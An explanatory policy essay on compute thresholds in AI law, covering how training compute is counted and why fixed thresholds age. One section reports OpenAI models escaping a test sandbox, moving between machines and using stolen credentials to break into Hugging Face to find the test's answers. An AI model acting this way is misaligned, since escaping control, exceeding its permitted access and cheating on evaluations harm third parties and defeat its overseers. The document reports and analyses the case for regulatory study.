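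President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but American legislators kept its threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. All three states use that threshold. In Congress, three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July 2026 and uses the same figure. The bill went to two House committees, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

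| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Legal effect | Revenue condition | Can the developer rebut coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26 | Notify the government, report on the security of the model's parameters, share safety test results | None | No |
| EU AI Act (duties apply from August 2025) | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | None | Yes |
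| California SB 53 (enacted September 2025) | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Safety framework, transparency and incident reporting | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Safety framework, transparency and incident reporting | – | – |
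| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill, July 2026) | 10^26, adjustable by rule | Safety framework and incident reporting; independent verification for the largest developers | Duties increase with the developer's size | – |

The executive order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind could help someone design a pathogen.

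The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how dangerous it is. Legislators were concerned about "catastrophic risk", such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They knew when they wrote the law that the compute threshold would miss some cases. They acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

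California also uses revenue to decide how much a developer must do. A company that crosses the 10^26 threshold but has annual revenue of $500 million or less must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only companies with higher revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

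The EU threshold works differently because exceeding it only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which is the underlying legal test. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a provider can argue that a model above the 10^25 threshold fails this test. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot rely on the safeguards it has added, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a provider may succeed simply because other companies' models have overtaken its own.

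The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In the pilot example, rebuttal corresponds to letting some healthy sixty-year-olds keep flying, and designation to grounding some unsafe younger pilots. Both reduce errors without changing the limit, but they require officials to judge individual models, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

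Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these procedures by fining providers of general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

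### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The executive order did not explain why the threshold was 10^26. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, is a useful comparison for both numbers. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. If the chips ran for 90 days at a third of their rated speed, they performed about 2 × 10^25 operations.

The EU limit was about half of GPT-4's likely training compute, and the American limit was about five times GPT-4's. The EU rule covered the strongest model of its day, while the American order probably covered no existing model and gave the government notice of the next generation. Erben and colleagues think EU legislators probably chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, also traced the number to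 the technology of 2023 and reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

Under the AI Act, only a "general-purpose" model can be classed as posing systemic risk. The Act defines such a model in words, as one that displays "significant generality" and performs many distinct tasks competently. Because few companies could apply that test with confidence, the Commission added a third number, an indicative threshold of 10^23 training operations for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text.

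The Commission derived this limit from a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters. It examined eight models of roughly that size, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. An earlier draft set a lower limit, based partly on models that universities and non-profit groups had trained only for research. The Commission raised the limit after deciding that those models did not represent what the Act should cover. Although carefully derived, the limit still reflects how commercial developers trained models around 2025. A model that exceeds the limit may still not meet the definition of a general-purpose model. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

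### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for compute starts with its link to capability. During pre-training, a language model's error in predicting the next token falls in a regular way as the number of operations grows, which researchers call a scaling law. Models that predict better also tend to perform better on other tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they fail. Each link is looser than the one before, so Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk.

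Developers can estimate compute in advance, whereas a regulator cannot test a model's capabilities before training or count its users before release. EU providers must make this estimate before pre-training starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to exceed 10^25 floating-point operations. The cost of compute rises in proportion to the amount used, so a high threshold tends to spare small companies without a separate test of size.

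The first filter that Heim and Koessler propose is meant only to show regulators which models exist and to make companies study the risks. Whether a model then needs expensive safeguards should depend on more precise evidence, such as tests of what it can do. A regulator could require precautions above a compute limit, but should let the developer drop them if they prove unnecessary. If the limit catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing. The approach helps less with dangerous models below the limit, because they are not examined further unless another rule covers them.

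They also argue that compute is hard to game, since a developer who trains with fewer operations usually gets a weaker model. Chip export controls were easier to game because Nvidia could reduce the one feature regulators measured and keep most of a chip's value. But developers can influence what counts as training. Erben and colleagues warn that each counting rule gives developers an incentive to use techniques that comply with its wording but avoid its purpose.

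Outsiders can in principle check how much compute a developer used to train a model, though regulators have only limited means of doing so. Cloud companies hold records of how many chips a customer used and for how long, but regulators may need new legislation or voluntary cooperation to get those records. Regulators can also compare a developer's declared total with the model's performance and investigate if the model is surprisingly good. To find undeclared training runs, they could keep a register of large computing clusters or protect employees who report violations. Erben and colleagues expect comprehensive verification to remain difficult without further laws or international agreements.

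### What counts as training compute

Pre-training is the easiest part to count. Llama 3.1 405B has 4.05 × 10^11 parameters, and Meta trained it on about 1.56 × 10^13 tokens, so the formula 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A developer can also start from its hardware:

C = chips × seconds × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically between 20% and 60%. An H100 is rated at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 16,384 of them would perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations in about 68 days.

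The two methods do not always agree so closely. Erben and colleagues found that, for 23 models with both kinds of estimate, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The Commission instead accepts any method the provider believes is accurate within 30%. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25. This makes the limit less exact than it looks, though it matters little for models whose compute differs by factors of ten.

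The American laws count "integer or floating-point" operations, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. Nearly all training uses floating-point arithmetic today, so the totals are the same. Researchers have built experimental language models, such as BitNet, that replace most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers. The Commission's instruction to count operations equally "independently of floating-point precision" covers shorter floating-point numbers, but doesn't make clear how a provider should count other kinds of arithmetic.

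The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used in all activities before release that are meant to enhance a model's capabilities, and SB 53 expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 against counting training that follows pre-training, because the scaling laws that justify a compute threshold describe pre-training and later training used comparatively few operations. They also argued that developers would have to keep measuring, since they fine-tune the same model many times.

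Some later training uses negligible compute. When the Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 3 405B model on Meta's Llama, one stage of training on preferred answers took about 5 × 10^20 operations, or 1/80,000 of the compute used for the original training. Reinforcement learning can take a much larger share. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training.

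How a developer counts reinforcement learning can also greatly change the total. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A count limited to the learning step would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play, because the moves depended on the program's state at the time and would have been of little use for training another model. The Commission's general rule, to count everything that contributes to a model's capabilities, would also include it. SB 53 does not specify whether self-play counts.

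Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. The Commission counts the operations used to generate this text toward a model's training compute, unless the text is publicly accessible. Rejected samples count too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data, since a developer could buy the same data from someone else and an auditor could hardly tell which model had written it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

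The difference can be larger than the training run itself. In the earlier distillation example, a model with 10 billion parameters is trained on 1 trillion tokens generated by a model with 100 billion. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 10^22 operations. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^23, or 2 × 10^24 if the developer keeps only one token in ten. In the latter case, the smaller model's total under the Commission's approach is about 2.1 × 10^24, some 34 times the training run alone. The Commission does not count the 6 × 10^24 operations used to train the larger model.

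A developer may run many experiments before it settles on a training method. The Commission and Erben and colleagues both exclude these experiments from the compute total, on the grounds that only the engineers, not the model, learned from them. The Commission also excludes safety testing. SB 53 refers to "the original training run", which suggests that separate experiments do not count in California either. Excluding experiments is practical because it is hard to say which of a laboratory's past experiments contributed to which model. But it also means that two companies can use very different amounts of compute to reach the same result and report the same total.

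**Combined models.** When a developer joins several models into one, the Commission adds up the compute behind all the parameters, so ten models trained with 10^25 operations each count as 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, because joining models seldom adds capabilities in proportion to the added compute. They concede that a developer could abuse their approach by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

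### Modifying another company's model

Many companies start from an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies such a model becomes responsible for the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

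The limit is relative to the original model's training compute because training on the same documents takes ten times as many operations if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed limit would therefore treat companies that modify large models more harshly for the same work. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit in 2025, but wanted a rule in place as companies spent more on them.

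SB 53 has no such fraction, and companies can read its definitions in two ways. It defines a frontier model by computing power that "shall include" the original training run and any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which suggests a cumulative count. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a company counts only its own operations.

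Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another then applies 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to it.

| Rule and reading | Amount the company compares | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, cumulative | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^26 | The company is a frontier developer |
| California, own compute only | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | The law does not cover the company |
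| EU guidelines, original figure known | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | The company is not the provider |
| EU guidelines, original figure unknown | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | The company is the provider of a model with systemic risk |

The two EU results differ because of a compute figure that perhaps only the original developer has. If that developer publishes the figure, the second company's limit rises ninefold and the company is no longer responsible, even though it has used twice the compute at which the Act would presume systemic risk in a model trained from scratch. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could decide that such a company is a provider.

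In California, the choice of reading matters most for small companies. If the original model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, a start-up that fine-tuned it with another 10^20 could become a frontier developer under the cumulative reading, because the total exceeds the limit. It would then have to publish a report on the modified model and report safety incidents, though its low revenue would exempt it from the heavier duties. This result conflicts with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The own-compute reading is probably better, because it avoids this problem and follows the definition of a frontier developer more closely.

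It also leaves a gap when two companies train the same model in turn. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another continues the training with 9 × 10^25 more, the total is 1.8 × 10^26, but neither company has crossed the limit on its own. The EU's one-third rule would make the second company a provider, because it used as much compute as the first.

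## Why a fixed compute threshold stops matching the models it was meant to cover

Training-compute thresholds are subject to both of the trends that can make a numerical limit outdated. Developers use more compute for training, so unexceptional models rise above the threshold. They also find more efficient ways to train, so capable models can stay below it.

How much each error matters depends on what the threshold is for. In California's statute, as the California Department of Technology quotes it, the term "frontier model" is meant to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A model leaves that frontier when others overtake it, but being overtaken does not make it any less able to cause the harms that worried legislators, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

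### More models rise above the line

A California Assembly committee analysis described the state law's targets as developers that "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". An amount that is extraordinary one year may be common a few years later.

The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models and their training compute. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model it identified above 10^25 operations. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 such models from 12 developers. The count is approximate because many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch often estimates it from the hardware, the size of the model and its training data, or the model's test results. The count also leaves out models that companies never announced.

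In *How Many AI Models Will Exceed Compute Thresholds?* (2025), Epoch extrapolated past trends in the largest training runs and in the number of notable models. It projected about 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total compute available for training each year, divided it among large and small models in roughly the proportions seen in earlier years, and counted the models above each threshold. By the end of 2028 they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26, both with 90% confidence. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before.

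Few of these additions would be at the frontier. Kumar and Manning also forecast the number of models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run up to that point. Their median forecast was only 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, or about 60 in total. If the total above 10^25 reaches 200, near the middle of their range, most of those models will have used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run at the time of their release.

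Both forecasts assume that developers keep putting more compute into training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cites an Epoch estimate that pre-training compute for language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, and adds that growth seems to have slowed since. If companies use more of their chips to run models, fewer models will cross the thresholds than Kumar and Manning expect.

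Covering too many models is a more serious problem under some laws than others. As training compute grows, it is more urgent for the EU, whose threshold is lower and whose duties apply regardless of a provider's revenue, although providers there can contest coverage.

### The same capability takes less compute each year

Suppose that reaching a certain capability takes C₀ operations today, and that better methods divide this amount by r every year. After t years it takes

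C = C₀ / r^t

If r is 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 27, or about 4 × 10^24, after three years. A model with this capability would then be well below both the American and EU thresholds.

The best-known estimate of r comes from Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.

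| Rate | Yearly reduction | Compute after three years for a capability that took 10^26 | Time until it takes only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 3.0-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Halving every 14 months (slow end) | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 47 months |
| Halving every 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| Halving every 5 months (fast end) | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 | 17 months |

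The central estimate is close to the illustration, but after three years the slow and fast ends of the range differ by a factor of about 25.

DeepSeek's V3 model offers a rough check. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25, six times as much. V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher on common tests of knowledge. A sixfold saving in 21 months is equivalent to 2.8-fold a year, and because V3 was the better model, the real saving was larger. V3's training compute was below the EU threshold, unlike GPT-4's.

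Other research suggests that a single rate is too simple. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, found somewhat faster progress. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the gains by removing individual innovations from small models and measuring what was lost. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, while the earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the difference came from improvements that save more compute in larger models, especially the switch to the transformer, the architecture that most language models now use. They conclude that small models have improved much more slowly than people assumed.

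The compute savings measured in large training runs may not be available to a developer with little compute, which is mildly reassuring about models far below a threshold but less so about models just below it. None of these studies measured dangerous capabilities directly, and the compute needed to help with a cyberattack could fall faster or slower than the compute needed to predict text.

### Why raising the number solves only half the problem

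On Kumar and Manning's forecast, raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would cut the number of models it covers at the end of 2028 from 103–306 to 45–148. But it would also bring forward the date at which developers can reach any given capability without crossing the threshold. At the central estimate of efficiency, the compute needed for that capability falls tenfold in 27 months, so each tenfold increase in the threshold brings the date forward by 27 months.

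Raising the threshold may be reasonable if the law aims to cover the frontier, since most of the models it exempts will have fallen behind. But if the aim is to catch a fixed level of danger, raising it is a mistake. A model trained with 10^25 operations in 2028 would be about as capable as one trained with 2 × 10^26 in 2025. A developer who uses the same amount of compute every year is therefore training a more dangerous model each time, and a regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same level of danger. The officials who raised the limits on computer exports faced the same conflict, because weapons designers could still use the slower machines.

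Defenders of thresholds can reasonably argue that a high threshold still gives governments early notice of what smaller models will be able to do a few years later. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that efficiency also helps the developers with the most compute, because they can use the improved methods in larger training runs. They will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability before smaller developers can reproduce it. The notice is useful only if someone uses the time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software, and it does not make the later models subject to the law.

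### Inference after training

Training compute also predicts a model's capability less well when users can improve its answers by using more compute on each one. OpenAI showed this in September 2024 with o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its score on a difficult mathematics test rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning during training and the amount of inference compute used on each problem.

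Ord distinguishes between using this extra inference in deployment, to give customers better answers, and using it during training, to produce better data for the next model to learn from. Inference in deployment can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, says the existing thresholds do not address inference. That is right for deployment but too broad for training, since the European Commission counts at least some of the inference that developers use to generate training data.

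Ord cites estimates that increasing inference compute tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pre-training compute 3 to 10 times. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. Extra inference helps most with tasks that have many steps and tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. A model can use 1,000 times more inference compute on a hard problem than on an easy one.

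If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model, which at first limits its effect on the economy or its use in a large-scale attack. But Ord notes that this limit gives little protection against someone who wants only a few good answers, for instance about chemical or biological weapons. With the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^16 operations, or about a minute on one Nvidia A100 at its rated speed, so someone who needs ten such answers can easily afford the computing time.

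Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tests Ord's argument against published benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* and defends thresholds. The paper came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposed treaty to halt the development of superintelligence depends on compute thresholds. The conclusion therefore suits the institute, but the evidence still deserves attention.

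Ruiloba Portilla groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens the best ones in each group need to reach a given score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models in the 10^25 group needed about 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while those in the 10^24 group needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the two figures differ only by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. By either measure, a developer can train a model with a tenth of the compute and get the same score by using noticeably more than ten times as many tokens on each answer.

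The exchange takes less compute than these figures suggest, because they count tokens rather than operations. Models trained with less compute usually have fewer parameters, so they use fewer operations per token. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, a common rule of thumb, the smaller model needs about 4.5 times as many operations per answer, not 14.

Extra inference can replace training only up to a point. In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. This weakens the fear that someone could use extra inference to make a model trained with 10^24 operations perform like one trained with 10^27. At 14 to 25 times as many tokens for each tenfold difference in training compute, closing that gap would take between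 2,700 and 16,000 times as many tokens, and the gains would probably stop long before then.

Large models seem to have an even greater advantage on harder tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train. It gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a customer-service test. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, small models will have the most trouble with long and difficult tasks, which include many of the dangerous ones.

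The relationship between the number of tokens a model uses at inference and its test scores may still change. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, and on some tests they keep improving for longer as they use more. A training compute threshold of 10^26 operations therefore does not put a fixed limit on how capable a model below it can be. Ruiloba Portilla accepts that anyone who sets a threshold should allow for the capability that inference can add.

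### Inference during training, and reinforcement learning

Developers also use inference during training when a model generates attempts for reinforcement learning. Ord reports that xAI trained Grok 4 with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, or roughly 10^26 operations. California's definition counts both, so the law covers a model like this.

Two models trained with the same total compute can now differ widely in capability, depending on how their developers divided it between pre-training and later training. Ord observes that Grok 4's performance did not seem to improve much for the large amount of compute invested, and suspects that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient at this scale. In contrast, DeepSeek used only about a fifth of R1's compute for training after pre-training, and this turned an ordinary language model into a strong reasoning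 model.

Ord worries more about a cycle in which a developer lets a model think for a long time about many problems, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model of similar size to produce answers of that quality immediately. The developer then repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero improved at Go in a similar way. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for its successor, o3.

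Such a cycle could undermine a threshold more thoroughly than inference in deployment, because the improvement becomes part of the model and doesn't require extra compute for every answer. The count also partly restarts each round, because the European Commission excludes the compute used to train the model that generates the data. If each round takes 5 × 10^24 operations and trains a new model from scratch, a developer can complete ten rounds without any model reaching 10^25. If the developer keeps training the same model instead, its total passes 10^25 soon after the second round.

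Ruiloba Portilla finds this argument harder to dismiss. Falling costs make the cycle easier to run, but we can't tell from the data whether companies are running it. The cost of running one broad set of AI tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimate varies widely with the method. Developers are also choosing smaller models and training them on more text. Model size, relative to the size that would make the best use of the training compute, has fallen by about half every 15 months.

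The trend towards training small models for longer partly helps the threshold cover the models it was meant to cover. A small model trained for longer than is efficient takes less compute to run than a larger model of the same quality, but more compute to train. Developers who reduce inference compute this way move closer to the threshold, at least if they train their models on ordinary text and not on another model's answers.

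### Distillation and decentralised training

Distillation transfers capabilities using a small fraction of the compute originally needed to develop them. In January 2025, DeepSeek took Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's R1 model. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same Qwen model, the result solved only 47%.

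If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold of 10^25. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train the original model, so the distilled model's total stayed well below the threshold. A company that modifies a model with so little compute also falls far short of the one-third threshold that would make it the provider.

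A smaller model usually performs somewhat worse than the model it learned from, and may not match it on tasks outside the examples. Someone also has to build the stronger model first. But a compute threshold covers the stronger model and misses the smaller ones, which take much less compute to train, even when they have most of the capability that justified regulating the stronger one.

Ansari summarises a related list by Pistillo and Villalobos of ways to reach frontier capability below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or use more inference than would normally be efficient. Only the last needs no additional training. The first three build on compute already used by someone else or in an earlier project, so how well they work depends heavily on whether the law adds that compute to the new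 model's total.

In decentralised training, groups of chips in different places train one model over the internet. Regulators who rely on cloud companies' records may not notice the run if each company hosts only a small part of it, even though a model above the threshold stays above it because the number of operations does not fall. Applying a threshold also requires identifying a responsible developer. If twenty organisations contribute 10^25 operations each, the total is 2 × 10^26, twice California's threshold, though each contributed only a tenth of that threshold. A court would have to decide whether to treat them as one developer.

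Decentralised training is so far a minor gap in the threshold's coverage. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Decentralised training would have to grow enormously before it mattered as much as distillation, which developers already use routinely.

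### Claude models below 10^26

The most direct evidence that the American threshold has begun to miss important models is a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. In December 2026, he said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies, so a definition of the "frontier" would be expected to cover its new models.

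The statement is about most of the models, which may not include the most capable ones. Companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones, and if only the small ones fall below 10^26, the definition still covers the most capable models. If some of the most capable models also fall below it, the definition already fails by California's own standard. The figure may also leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which count toward the legal total, so a model with a pre-training total below 10^26 could still be above the legal threshold.

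A developer that has trained even one frontier model remains subject to the law, even if its other models are below the threshold. But the duty to publish a report on each new model applies only to frontier models, and the definition of a reportable incident also refers to them. Anthropic could therefore be subject to the law while most of its new models are outside those duties.

The two main thresholds seem to be ageing differently. The EU's threshold of 10^25 already covered more than 30 models by mid-2025, including some that newer models had overtaken. California's threshold of 10^26 may be missing capable models while covering few ordinary ones. Several Claude models could easily fall between the two, and would then be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not count as frontier models in California.

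### Whether the Hugging Face break-in fell under the rules

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software packages, then moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face and look for the test's answers.

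OpenAI said its models spent "a substantial amount of inference compute" looking for a way onto the internet. None of that compute would count towards a training compute threshold. Hacking also suits heavy use of inference compute, because an attempted break-in either works or fails, and a model can keep trying.

The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's latest public model. KQED cites a Bloomberg report of three models in all.

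| Question | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Did the law apply to OpenAI? | Almost certainly | Almost certainly, because of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Were the models above the threshold? | Not publicly established | Very probably |
| Does the law cover an unreleased model? | Yes, if it is above 10^26 | Unclear |
| Did OpenAI have to report the break-in? | No, according to the state | Possibly |

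**California.** OpenAI has far more than $500 million in annual revenue and has very likely trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. Whether each model in the break-in exceeded that number is less clear, because leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use in training. The definition of a frontier model does not require a release, so the unreleased model would qualify if its training took enough compute.

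Even so, the law requires a report only after a "critical safety incident", a term New York and Illinois define in the same words. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*), and no such harm occurred.

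The fourth kind requires no harm, but a frontier model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it is unclear whether they tried to hide it.

KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because the test was meant to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. The wording favours their reading, but they consider the last condition the hardest to meet because nobody was injured, the financial damage was limited, and the link to a future catastrophe is remote.

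*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. On the public evidence, the law's definition of an incident excluded the break-in, and lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would not have changed that. The law had this gap from the start rather than developing it with age, since developers were already testing unreleased models internally when the legislature passed it.

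Arnold and Llerena also object that the law requires an incident report only once it is established that a model was deceptive or that the risk has grown, even though officials need such reports to find out whether either is true.

The proposed changes also concern incidents and testing. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the Governor of California announced recommendations for wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

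Training GPT-5.6 Sol very probably took more than 10^25 operations, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken almost four times that many two years earlier. If OpenAI offered the model in the EU, the AI Act presumed that it posed systemic risk, and OpenAI had to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

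The break-in could meet this definition if it exposed personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right. In July it was still unclear whether the models had taken any of Hugging Face's customer or partner data. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, is more specific and gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks.

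The unreleased model is a harder case, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly concern companies that place a model on the EU market. The duty to notify the Commission arises before release, but it is less clear which other duties apply to a model that only its developer uses. Ansari cites Pistillo's finding that, with only narrow exceptions, the Act covers AI systems used internally, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties apply to inference inside a company. The Commission also could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August, about two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

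## AI definitions that name an architecture or a training method

Several AI laws also define the models they cover by how developers build them: the techniques they use, the number of parameters, the training data, or whether the model learns from another model. These definitions age when developers change their methods. If a law makes a technique a condition of coverage, models built another way fall outside it, but a technique mentioned only as an example doesn't limit what the law covers.

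### The list of techniques in the 2021 proposal

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 for the AI Act defined an AI system as software that developers had made with at least one technique listed in an annex. The software also had to generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, for "human-defined objectives". The annex listed three groups of techniques:

- machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning
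- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that human specialists have written down
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (updating an estimate as evidence arrives), and search and optimisation methods

The last group covered much ordinary software. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to past sales uses a statistical approach to make a prediction, and a delivery company's route planner uses optimisation to make a recommendation. The list would have covered nearly every existing AI system. The other conditions were more likely to leave gaps, since a chatbot that can attempt almost any task does not obviously have a given set of human-defined objectives.

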